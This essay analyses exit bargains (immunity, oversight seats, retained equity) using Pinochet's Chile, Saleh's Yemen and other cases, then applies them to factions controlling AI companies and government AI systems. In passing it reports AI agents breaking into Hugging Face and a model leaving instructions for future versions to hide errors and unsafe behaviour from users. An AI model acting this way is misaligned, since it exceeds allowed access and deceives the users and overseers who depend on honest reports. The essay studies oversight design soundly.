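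Neither the government nor the army called a meeting of the National Security Council in 1990 or 1993, although the military government had designed it for such moments. A 1989 reform had added a civilian and ended the commanders' majority, so neither side could be sure of winning a vote. A meeting would also have contradicted the army's claim that nothing unusual was happening. Pinochet got more by frightening ministers and letting them guess what would satisfy him. Weeks finds that this uncertainty often led the government to concede, and the government had no way to punish the army for bypassing official channels.

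### A convicted general and a failed impeachment

In the third of Weeks's cases, the army resisted a court. On 30 May 1995 the Supreme Court sentenced two men for the murder of Orlando Letelier, a former ambassador, in Washington in 1976. Manuel Contreras, the retired general who had run Pinochet's secret police, received seven years in prison, and Brigadier Pedro Espinoza received six. Pinochet had excluded the murder from his 1978 amnesty under pressure from the United States.

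Contreras and Espinoza had 48 hours to report to a new prison at Punta Peuco. The army said the building was not secure. Soldiers took Contreras to a naval hospital, where he complained of a hernia. Espinoza went to prison in June, but Contreras stayed in hospital. In July, about a thousand officers held a "picnic" outside the prison to show their support.

Frei conceded a lot to end this. He ordered the state's lawyers to drop the cheque investigation, and his government promised not to actively pursue more human rights cases. Pinochet had wanted the defence ministry to take over the whole Punta Peuco prison, and the government offered to let army officers share guard duty there. Pinochet also asked for a pay rise of at least 14 per cent, and the government offered 8 per cent.

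The army accepted after the defence minister, Edmundo Pérez Yoma, threatened to resign. Officers trusted him more than anyone else in the cabinet and did not want to lose him. Contreras then went to prison after defying the court for more than four months. His imprisonment was a defeat for the army, since he was the best-known organiser of the repression after Pinochet, but the army had still treated a Supreme Court order as negotiable.

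In January 1998, five deputies from Frei's own party announced that they would seek to impeach Pinochet once he retired from the army and took up the lifetime senate seat the constitution gave former presidents. A law passed in the military government's last weeks barred Congress from judging anything done before 11 March 1990, so the deputies could not accuse him of anything he had done as dictator. They relied on his conduct as army commander under elected presidents, and wrote that they were accusing one retired general rather than the army.

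The army would not accept the distinction. On 6 March its generals gave Pinochet the honorary title of commander-in-chief *benemérito*, roughly "emeritus". Officers telephoned members of Congress. A retired general, interviewed in uniform, said that every general who had served under Pinochet felt accused too. Frei opposed the motion because he wanted a good start with the next commander, and former Aylwin ministers lobbied against it. The motion failed in April by 62 votes to 55, with one abstention.

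Weeks argues that Chile's armed forces left official channels when they saw a threat to the institution's integrity or constitutional role, and mostly kept to them otherwise. This was difficult for Chile's presidents because the army counted an inquiry into Pinochet's family finances as such a threat. But when a disaster killed more than a hundred people in Santiago in 1993 and Aylwin avoided declaring a state of catastrophe, which would have put the local army commander in charge, officers resented it but complained through the defence ministry. In 1998 the air force commander accepted a delay to the new aircraft he wanted.

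### How elected governments wore the protections down

Aylwin did not have the votes to change the rules, so his officials looked for leeway within them. Under the armed forces law, commanders proposed promotions and the president ordered them. Its drafters had not foreseen that a president could refuse to give the order. In October 1990 Pinochet tried to rearrange the army's high command on his own authority, and Aylwin rejected two of the names. *Chile: A Time of Reckoning* (International Commission of Jurists, 1992) reports that the army relied on the text of the armed forces law, but the comptroller general, an independent official who checks the legality of decrees, ruled for the president.

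The president's power over promotions turned out to be strong, because he could force an officer he disliked to retire by promoting younger officers over him. Martínez Sarrasague, citing the political scientist Claudio Fuentes, reports that no officer implicated in human rights abuses won promotion under Aylwin.

The government also treated the 1989 floor on military spending as a ceiling, raising the budget only with inflation while the economy grew. Defence spending fell from 15.6 per cent of the state budget in 1990 to 10.25 per cent in 1994, and from 2.7 to 1.83 per cent of GDP. Weeks gives higher shares of national income, 4.2 per cent in 1990 and 2.64 per cent in 1996, so the two series must measure different things, but both fall by about a third. He adds that the armed forces did not suffer much, because the floor still ruled out serious cuts.

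Chile's courts limited the amnesty. Human rights lawyers argued that a disappeared person whose body had not been found was legally still a kidnap victim, so the crime was continuing and an amnesty for acts up to 1978 could not cover it. In June 1999 the Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in a case against five officers. The armed forces protested and tried to negotiate a way around the decision, but they did not send out troops.

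By then General Ricardo Izurieta had succeeded Pinochet as army commander, and he wanted to modernise the army and improve its reputation. When British police arrested Pinochet in London in October 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge, the army issued angry statements but otherwise left the matter to Frei's government, which was also trying to bring him home. The National Security Council met four times over the case, giving ministers and commanders a place to talk. In the 1999 presidential election, the right's candidate kept his distance from Pinochet to win centrist votes.

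In May 2000 the commanders lunched together in a fashionable Santiago restaurant to protest against the legal proceedings that awaited Pinochet at home. The press named the protest after the table napkins. In 2003 a later army commander, Juan Emilio Cheyre, said publicly that the military government's human rights violations had no justification. But according to Human Rights Watch's *Discreet Path to Justice?* (2003), the president still could not remove the commanders after thirteen years of democracy.

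A 2005 constitutional reform abolished the appointed senators and let the president dismiss commanders. It also reduced the Council to an advisory body that could no longer convene itself, and made every organ of the state responsible for guaranteeing the institutional order, instead of the armed forces. The military made no serious attempt to stop the reform.

### Whether the enclaves failed

Martínez Sarrasague argues that the enclaves did not preserve the military's autonomy, at least on the terms the military had set. The promotions law gave the president a veto, and the minimum budget became the maximum. In its first decade the Council met only fifteen times, never voted, and never met at the commanders' request. The worst crises came from barracks revolts or hints of them, the oldest tactic of Latin American armies. He thinks the appointed senators and the large majorities needed for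 constitutional change protected the military's privileges better than any power the commanders themselves could use.

The Council was probably more important than the record of its meetings suggests. According to Weeks, both Aylwin and Frei sometimes called a meeting when the commanders were discussing whether to call one, because the presidents did not want to look as if they had been forced to attend.

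Martínez Sarrasague also claims that the enclaves did some good by stopping civilians from attempting purges or deep budget cuts of the kind that helped set off the revolts in Argentina, and so pushing both sides towards negotiation. This is plausible but hard to test. He concedes that he cannot point to a particular crisis the enclaves prevented. Argentina's army was also divided and had just lost a war, so it might have rebelled under any rules.

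His main argument is persuasive about the long run but less so about the period Pinochet cared about most. Pinochet was 82 when he left the army, and no Chilean court had tried him. His serious legal trouble began only when he travelled abroad, where Chile's constitution could not protect him. A judge in Chile later charged him, but an appeals court found him mentally unfit for trial. If the arrangement was meant to keep Pinochet and his circle safe into old age, it mostly worked, and command of the army protected him more than the Council did. His successors inherited weaker privileges and had less reason to take risks to keep them.

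### Yemen

On 23 November 2011, after months of mass protests, Saleh signed an exit agreement sponsored by the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of neighbouring monarchies. PA-X's *Agreement/Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) Initiative* (2011), an entry in a database of peace agreements, records that he signed as president and as chairman of his party, the General People's Congress. He kept the party post after giving up the presidency.

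Yemen's parliament passed the immunity law on 21 January 2012. It gave Saleh "complete immunity from legal and judicial prosecution", as quoted in Amnesty International's *Immunity law deals blow to victims of abuses* (2012). His aides received immunity only for political crimes that were not terrorist acts. Human Rights Watch (2012) objected that this might still include the deadly attacks on protesters in 2011. According to Hürriyet Daily News's *Yemen grants immunity to President and aides*, many Yemenis had understood the November deal to protect Saleh and his family only over the killing of protesters, but the cabinet's draft covered his whole 33 years in power and everyone who had worked for him.

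Saleh's son meanwhile commanded the Republican Guard, which activists blamed for most of those attacks, and a nephew led another force. An interim government had to get armed men out of the cities first and then restructure the military. Morocco World News described the capital as still heavily armed after some checkpoints had been removed and some units had returned to barracks. Saleh therefore had immunity while his relatives still held their commands, and his loyalists made up half of the government that was supposed to remove them.

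The new president, Saleh's former deputy Abd Rabbu Mansour Hadi, ordered the Republican Guard abolished as a separate force in December 2012 and sent Saleh's son abroad as an ambassador in April 2013. Formally, this was more than Aylwin had managed in four years, but Hadi had moved the commanders and renamed the units without replacing most of the officers and soldiers, many of whom owed their careers to the Saleh family.

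In September 2014 the Houthis, a northern movement that Saleh had fought repeatedly as president, took Sanaa. Units loyal to Saleh stood aside or helped. It is unclear how many soldiers were following him and how many saw no reason to die for Hadi, which weakens the episode as evidence of lasting personal command. That November the UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed Saleh as a threat to Yemen's peace. He and the Houthis went on to fight an open war against Hadi's government and its foreign backers. Their alliance broke down in December 2017, when the Houthis killed him.

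Pinochet's power came from his post, which went to someone with other plans when he retired. Saleh had spread his power among relatives and clients who had no other options. Immunity gave them no reason to cooperate with a restructuring that would end their careers, and under the deal, Saleh's own immunity did not depend on their cooperation.

### What held these armies back

Pinochet and Saleh both needed other people to obey them. In 1989 Pinochet sought officers' support by telling them at meetings that the incoming coalition wanted to cut the forces' size and funding, as Weeks (2000) describes in *Waiting for Cincinnatus*. But in late 1990 an anonymous letter signed "Members of the Army" suggested that some officers wanted him out. The navy and air force neither joined his shows of force nor criticised them, so he could not have counted on them in a coup. Saleh's army had already split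 in March 2011, when one of its most powerful generals sided with the protesters. A force of machines might not have this check, because it depends on soldiers who can withhold their support.

An army's commander can threaten the people who fund it, but he also has to pay his soldiers, so he can't do without those people for long. The late payments that angered Chilean officers in 1993 came from a civilian ministry, and in 1995 Pinochet had to ask the government for his army's pay rise and settle for little more than half of what he wanted.

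Troop movements are hard to hide. The 1990 alert surprised ministers, but they learned of it the same day and could start negotiating. The commandos of 1993 were meant to be seen. Such displays also left a public record, which gave the deputies grounds to accuse Pinochet in 1998. In Sanaa, reporters could see which checkpoints were gone and that the city was still full of weapons.

Chilean governments could wait for aging commanders to leave, and Frei more or less did. Pinochet was 75 at the time of the liaison exercise, and the heads of the navy and the air force, who could also have stayed until 1998, had both retired by the end of 1991. Age was less of a limit in Yemen, because Saleh had already placed a younger generation of his family in command.

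Neither army could support itself. Chile's copper money bought weapons but covered only about a seventh of military spending, and the army relied on foreign suppliers for those weapons. The United States blocked all but limited arms transfers while Contreras was free, which gave officers who were modernising their forces a reason to give him up. Saleh's units had also depended on state money. After he lost the presidency, he could not sustain them indefinitely on family loyalty, so he needed a partner that could capture the ministries for him.

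## Immunity and seats on oversight bodies

A faction that leaves with only immunity and some seats on an oversight body has nothing to fight with, unlike Saleh, whose relatives still commanded troops. A successor will therefore usually prefer to grant these two demands, but it has to be careful about the terms, because some versions of each are harmless and others come close to a reserved domain.

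### What a grant of immunity could cover

A government can promise not to prosecute someone, or it can bar others from suing him for damages. Either protection can cover what he has already done or what he might do later.

American law limits the immunity that a pardon can give. Augustus Garland, an Arkansas lawyer, sat in the Confederate congress, and President Andrew Johnson pardoned him in 1865. Congress had by then required lawyers in the federal courts to swear that they had never supported the rebellion, which Garland could not do. In *Ex parte Garland* (1866), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that his pardon excused him from the oath. The majority held that a president can pardon an offence at any time after it is committed, even before any charge. A pardon cannot cover future offences. The Constitution also limits the power to federal offences, so prosecutors can still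 bring charges under state law.

A presidential pardon would leave the leaders of an AI company exposed to many other legal threats. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, federal regulators, congressional committees and foreign governments among those investigating alleged harms from AI. In November 2026 California sued the developer OpenAI, and a presidential pardon could not end that lawsuit. The state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The best known was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

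In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. A president who misused the government's AI systems through official orders might therefore already have most of the protection he would otherwise bargain for. His aides and contractors would not have this immunity, and a successor would need their help to learn how the systems worked.

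Civil immunity is harder to justify because it denies compensation to the people the faction injured. The state could instead take over the faction's liability, so that victims claim from the treasury and the faction keeps its money. This costs the public more, but it spreads the cost of a peaceful handover beyond the victims.

Criminal immunity for future acts would be a licence to commit crimes, so a successor should refuse it. Civil protection for future acts is more common, since legislatures often limit what an industry owes for accidents. The objection to civil protection is that a faction still running an AI system would have less reason to run it carefully.

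### Misuse that outlasts the handover

Even an immunity limited to past acts is hard to define when the system that carried them out is still running. Suppose a government has engineers train a monitoring system in March to flag opposition organisers. It leaves office in June with immunity for everything done up to that date. The police keep using the system, and in September they detain a trade unionist because it flagged him. The immunity covers the March order, but it is unclear whether the people who gave it are also responsible for the detention.

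Chile's courts held that the amnesty did not cover unsolved kidnappings because the crime was still going on. If a court treated the monitoring system the same way, the faction's immunity would protect it very little. But if the immunity covers everything that follows from the March order, the faction has in effect obtained immunity for the future. A reasonable compromise would protect people for decisions they made before the handover, on condition that they tell the successor about every system still operating because of those decisions. Anyone who knew of such a system and didn't disclose it would lose protection for whatever it did afterwards.

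Immunity is also difficult to define because an AI system can cause harm that nobody intended, whereas an amnesty for soldiers usually concerns things that soldiers did or ordered. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes OpenAI's finding that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, began during training to leave instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If something like this led to harm two years later, an immunity for "misuse" might not cover the developers, because they had not misused anything. An immunity for "harm caused by AI systems" would cover them, along with accidents that nobody had discovered when the two sides signed.

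Both sides would want to settle such questions from the records, which the faction is likely to hold. A system's logs can record what instructions people gave it, what it did and who changed the model. They could be better evidence than prosecutors usually get against an army, where many orders are spoken. But the faction could delete the logs, or withhold them for reasons that sound respectable.

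A recent case involving a cooperative company shows how strong those reasons can be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic, which shared internal data and let METR interview its researchers. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publication would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right, but a faction hiding a crime could make the same argument, and only someone who had seen the evidence could tell the two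 cases apart.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

A successor can make immunity depend on telling the truth, as South Africa did after apartheid. Its Truth and Reconciliation Commission could grant amnesty only to individuals who applied for it, had acted for political reasons and fully disclosed what they had done. A successful applicant was freed from both criminal and civil liability. Anyone who stayed silent or left something out could still face trial.

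This works only if silence is risky. Let F be the penalty someone faces if investigators find an act he has not disclosed, d the chance that they will find it without his help, and r what he loses by disclosing it, for instance in reputation. He does better by disclosing only if

r < dF.

If r is 10 and F is 100, both invented values, d has to be above 10 per cent. In South Africa the threat of prosecution was weaker than it looked. In 1996 a court acquitted Magnus Malan, a former defence minister, and other officers of murder, which gave senior commanders less reason to apply for amnesty.

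A faction that holds the only copy of the logs can make d very small. A successor should therefore get a copy to an independent custodian before it agrees to anything. It could also refuse immunity for any period with missing logs, so that deleting them would no longer help the faction. Some honest people would lose immunity because a disk failed, so the rule would need an appeal process.

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is a partial precedent in AI. It would have shielded AI developers from some civil suits over errors their products made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used them at work. In return, developers would have had to publish technical information about the model, including its known limitations, and keep it up to date. The bill did not protect developers from liability for recklessness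 or wilful misconduct. It was due to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then. In October 2026 Crowell & Moring described Congress as considering another bill, the FRONTIER Act, on risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation.

The RISE Act is a useful model because it makes a developer's protection depend on continued disclosure. An exit bargain would need much more, because the bill concerned future accidents, while an outgoing faction would worry most about past crimes. A published description of a model also reveals little about what a particular minister or executive did with it.

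Disclosure is risky for the faction because a successor could later revoke the immunity and still have the confession. American courts have a partial remedy called use immunity. Prosecutors may still charge a witness who has testified under it, but they may not use his testimony or any evidence derived from it. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress on these terms in 1987. A jury later convicted him of three offences, including the destruction of documents. In 1990 an appeals court set the convictions aside because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at the trial, and the prosecutor dropped the case the following year.

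Use immunity can protect someone well even though it formally leaves him open to prosecution. But it depends on judges who will throw out a case that the government badly wants to win, and a faction that had spent years weakening the courts would have little reason to trust them to do that.

### What a seat is worth

A seat on an oversight body may give its holder the right to argue and perhaps to publish a dissent. It may also give access to information, such as test results and incident reports. A veto is much stronger, because the holder can stop a decision that everyone else supports. The strongest power is appointing other members or the people who run the system, because someone who can replace members will eventually get their votes too.

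A faction's representative on an oversight body who sees what investigators have requested also learns which logs put the faction at risk. If the faction's immunity depends on disclosure, she could warn her colleagues what they can no longer hide. A successor that grants both immunity and oversight seats should therefore exclude the faction's representatives from any investigation of the faction.

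A veto can come from a voting rule without anyone using the word. Suppose that a nine-member body oversees the government's AI systems and needs seven votes to order a shutdown. If the faction has three reserved seats, the other six members can't order one even if they all agree. On a body with n members that needs k votes, any n − k + 1 members can block a decision, and here

9 − 7 + 1 = 3.

Myanmar's generals had a veto of this kind with a quarter of the seats in parliament.

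One or two seats also matter. Suppose that there is a good case for a shutdown, so that each ordinary member has a 90 per cent chance of voting for it, independently of the others, while the faction's members always vote against. The chance of reaching seven votes is then:

| Reserved seats | Chance that the body orders the shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 0% |

In practice, members would talk to each other, so their votes would not be independent. But a faction with two seats would still need only one other member who has doubts to vote with it.

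The effect of the three seats also depends on what happens when the body can't agree. If the systems run until seven members vote to stop them, the faction can keep them running. If the systems stop unless seven members vote each year to renew their licence, the faction can shut them down by withholding its votes, which might be worse where hospitals or the tax office depend on them. If either decision needed only a simple majority of five, the three could still argue their case but could not decide the outcome alone.

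Even then, they might have more influence than their three votes give them. Suppose the three are the only members who have ever run the system, and they warn that a shutdown would corrupt the state's payment records. The other six would have no way to check this, and under the five-vote rule the three would need to persuade only two of them.

This deference is likely because even specialists can find the evidence difficult. METR reports that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were still very uncertain about it. A retired judge on the oversight body, given the same evidence, would probably follow whoever seemed to know most. The body therefore needs its own technical staff, or outside evaluators whose access does not depend on the faction's goodwill.

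### The White House accord

In the autumn of 2026, companies and governments were working out roles of this kind for the ordinary purpose of overseeing AI developers. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* describes its four layers of oversight. The companies are to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team make sure the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all this and receive the reports.

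These roles are fairly weak. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It also doesn't provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or a single method of testing, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose the auditor that reports on it. The directors' committee has more authority, and Baker Botts reads the accord as expecting it to ensure problems are fixed, but it is a committee of the company's own board. If the outgoing faction led the company, a successor that relied on the committee would leave oversight largely in that faction's hands.

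CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the companies on 3 December, after the ceremony, and agreed dates for parts of the accord. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same January date. The dates don't make the accord enforceable, but a missed one would be easy to see.

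Crowell & Moring mentions safety audits in Illinois and new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. A company has less freedom to pick a friendly auditor if a public body decides who is qualified.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had also pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development. This also gives a successor reason to be suspicious of a faction that offers inspections of finished systems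 only.

Anthropic acted first, giving six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors in October. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR's study of research speed had begun earlier, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

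UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access that Anthropic has created for evaluators. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only one at the highest level. An outgoing faction could offer the lowest level of access and truthfully call it independent oversight, so a successor would have to ask who controls publication.

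OpenAI's terms are narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company under "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's pilot is for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish what it learns from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

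Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. That seems right, at least for this first phase, because evaluators who can meet only the employees the company selects can give their views but have limited access. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

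Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. According to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The report also raises the question of who will pay the evaluators. A faction that paid its overseers could influence them without holding any seats.

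Even the best of these arrangements leaves the decisions with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could publish that finding but could not make Anthropic act as though the threshold had been crossed. Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

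In an exit bargain, either side could hold these roles. A successor could reasonably offer former rulers something like METR's position, with a right to inspect the state's AI systems and publish what they find. The former rulers could then warn the public if the new government used the systems against them. If a company's outgoing leaders keep some control of its models, the successor should want much more than METR's position for itself, because it would need the power to order changes.

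### Cheap concessions and nervous factions

The case for granting immunity and oversight seats is that the successor gives up little and can reverse both. An amnesty needs no budget, and a former minister with a vote on a committee can't shut down a power grid. If the faction abuses its seats, a legislature can abolish them. Immunity mainly harms the victims who will not see a trial, and it may harm future victims if later rulers come to expect the same treatment.

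Governments and courts have reversed promises of immunity. In 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Peru's amnesty laws had no legal effect. In 2003 Argentina's congress annulled two laws that protected officers from prosecution. The Supreme Court struck the laws down in 2005, and courts later convicted many officers of crimes committed in the 1970s. A US presidential pardon is harder to undo because a later president cannot withdraw it once it has taken effect.

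The better a faction knows this history, the less it will value a promise of immunity. Take again the faction that would leave power only for something worth at least 45 to it, and suppose that immunity would be worth 50 to it if it lasted and nothing if it did not. The faction will leave only if it thinks there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the immunity will last, since 0.9 × 50 = 45. Few rulers who have committed serious crimes could be that confident.

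The founder of an AI company might be in a different position, since she may have committed no crime and would still be rich after handing over control. If staying were worth 60 to her and leaving 55, the same immunity would be enough even if she thought it had only a one in ten chance of lasting. A successor could therefore start by offering immunity and a voice on the oversight body, and treat a refusal as a sign that the faction either greatly fears leaving or expects to do well by staying.

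## Retained equity in AI companies

The law already protects shares in an AI company, which makes them look like the most ordinary thing an outgoing faction might ask for. Some shares also let their holders choose who runs the company, so a successor that means to let the faction keep its money has to make sure the faction doesn't also keep control of the company.

### What a share carries

An ordinary share gives its holder part of whatever the company pays out and, if someone buys the company, part of the price. The holder can normally sell the share. It usually also carries a vote, most importantly for directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. Some companies also create special shares that let their holders appoint particular directors.

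Companies can split these rights between different classes of share. A successor could therefore ask the faction to swap its voting shares for the same number of non-voting ones, with the same income. Resale is harder to separate from income because fast-growing companies often pay no dividends. Without dividends, a shareholder has to sell her shares to get cash, so shares she could never sell would be worth little to her.

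Ordinary shares do not entitle their holder to a copy of the model weights or to time in the data centres, which the company owns or rents. A shareholder gets these through a separate contract or through directors who do what she asks.

### Egypt's military companies

Armies that own businesses have usually both managed them and received the income. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt set up the National Service Projects Organisation in 1979, partly to make the armed forces self-sufficient. It belongs to the defence ministry, and officers run it. Its companies have sold cement, pasta, bottled water and petrol, with advantages over private competitors such as conscript labour and exemption from income tax. The profits stay outside the ordinary state budget. Estimates of the military's share of the economy run from under 2 per cent, the figure President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi gave in 2016, to 40 per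 cent or more. Outsiders cannot determine the true share because the accounts are secret.

In December 2011, while generals governed Egypt after the fall of Hosni Mubarak, the army announced that it had lent the central bank $1 billion. A parliament can't easily discipline an army that is lending money to the state. The 2012 constitution, adopted under the elected president Mohamed Morsi, left the military budget to a council on which officers held about half the seats. The army overthrew Morsi in July 2013. It had many reasons, but a protected income was evidently not enough to keep it out of politics.

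A shareholder without votes has much less power than Egypt's generals. She can't hire her friends, hide the profits or decide how to spend them, and she receives the same amount per share as everyone else. If an outgoing faction's claim on an AI company were like this, the company would not be a reserved domain. But the claim may not be so limited, because AI companies differ widely in how they separate ownership from control.

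### Who owns OpenAI and who appoints its board

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit that had controlled the business, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Only the foundation could appoint and remove the company's directors, although Microsoft was the largest shareholder.

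Microsoft also had the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. That right came from a licence, so the list of shareholders would not have shown it. A successor should ask an outgoing faction to disclose its contracts with AI companies as well as its shares in them.

These percentages have probably fallen since, because OpenAI has raised more money. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*, so outsiders cannot check the current terms against a prospectus. It does not plan to list until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.

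The power to appoint a board may also give less control than it appears to. In November 2023, under OpenAI's earlier structure, the nonprofit's directors, who had no duty to increase profits for investors, dismissed Altman. Five days later he was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had fired him had resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it could hire the staff if they left. A faction with non-voting shares could exert similar pressure if the engineers were still loyal to it or feared that its departure would make their own shares worthless.

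### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's structure is easier to examine because the company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out the five share classes in the revised prospectus, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the number of directors the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect.

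| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven founders jointly | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | None |
| N | Strategic partners | None on ordinary matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than founders | Limited matters only | None |

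The founders own about 10 per cent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Their voting majority comes from a single Class F share, which Founder LLC holds for them. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, so four people can decide. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the founders' voting rights do not depend on the size of their stake and that issuing new shares cannot dilute them. A government that bought all the founders' ordinary shares would therefore not remove their voting majority and would have to bargain separately over the Class F share.

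Anthropic justifies the trust by arguing that AI may greatly harm or benefit people who have no contract with the company and whom ordinary corporate governance would not protect. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the outcome. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who had worked on the trust, describes the trust's financial claim as very small. It also describes a check on the trustees by a supermajority of stockholders, with the required supermajority growing as the technology became more powerful.

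The trust elects four of the seven directors, but it can dismiss the chief executive only through them, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He expects the founders largely to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. An earlier critique, summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the company's governance weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. On paper, the founders have more protection against public investors than the trust has against the founders, but it would take an open dispute between the trust and the founders to show who would win.

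The Class F share ends once most of the founders have gone. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. The share has a sunset clause of sorts, but its timing depends on when the founders leave. A successor trying to remove people from power would do better to insist on a fixed end date for any control they keep.

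### Bargaining over public stakes

In 2026 American politicians and AI companies were also discussing how much of these companies the public should own. With public ownership, the government would receive shares, while in an exit bargain it would let others keep theirs, but the arguments over price and control are much the same.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the largest government stake. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on AI companies, payable in stock. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, it would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, including providers of data centres and computing infrastructure. A fund with seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would hold the shares and pay the public 5 per cent a year. The government would use its votes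 and board seats to block decisions it thought harmful. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports Sanders' argument that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so a few technology billionaires should not get all the wealth it creates.

Owning half of a company may give the government less power than Sanders wants. If the government received half of Anthropic's Class A shares and the company's other terms stayed the same, it would have about 25 per cent of the votes on general matters (half of 49.9 per cent) and no say over the trust's four directors. The bill would have to override the special shares to give the public control in proportion to its ownership.

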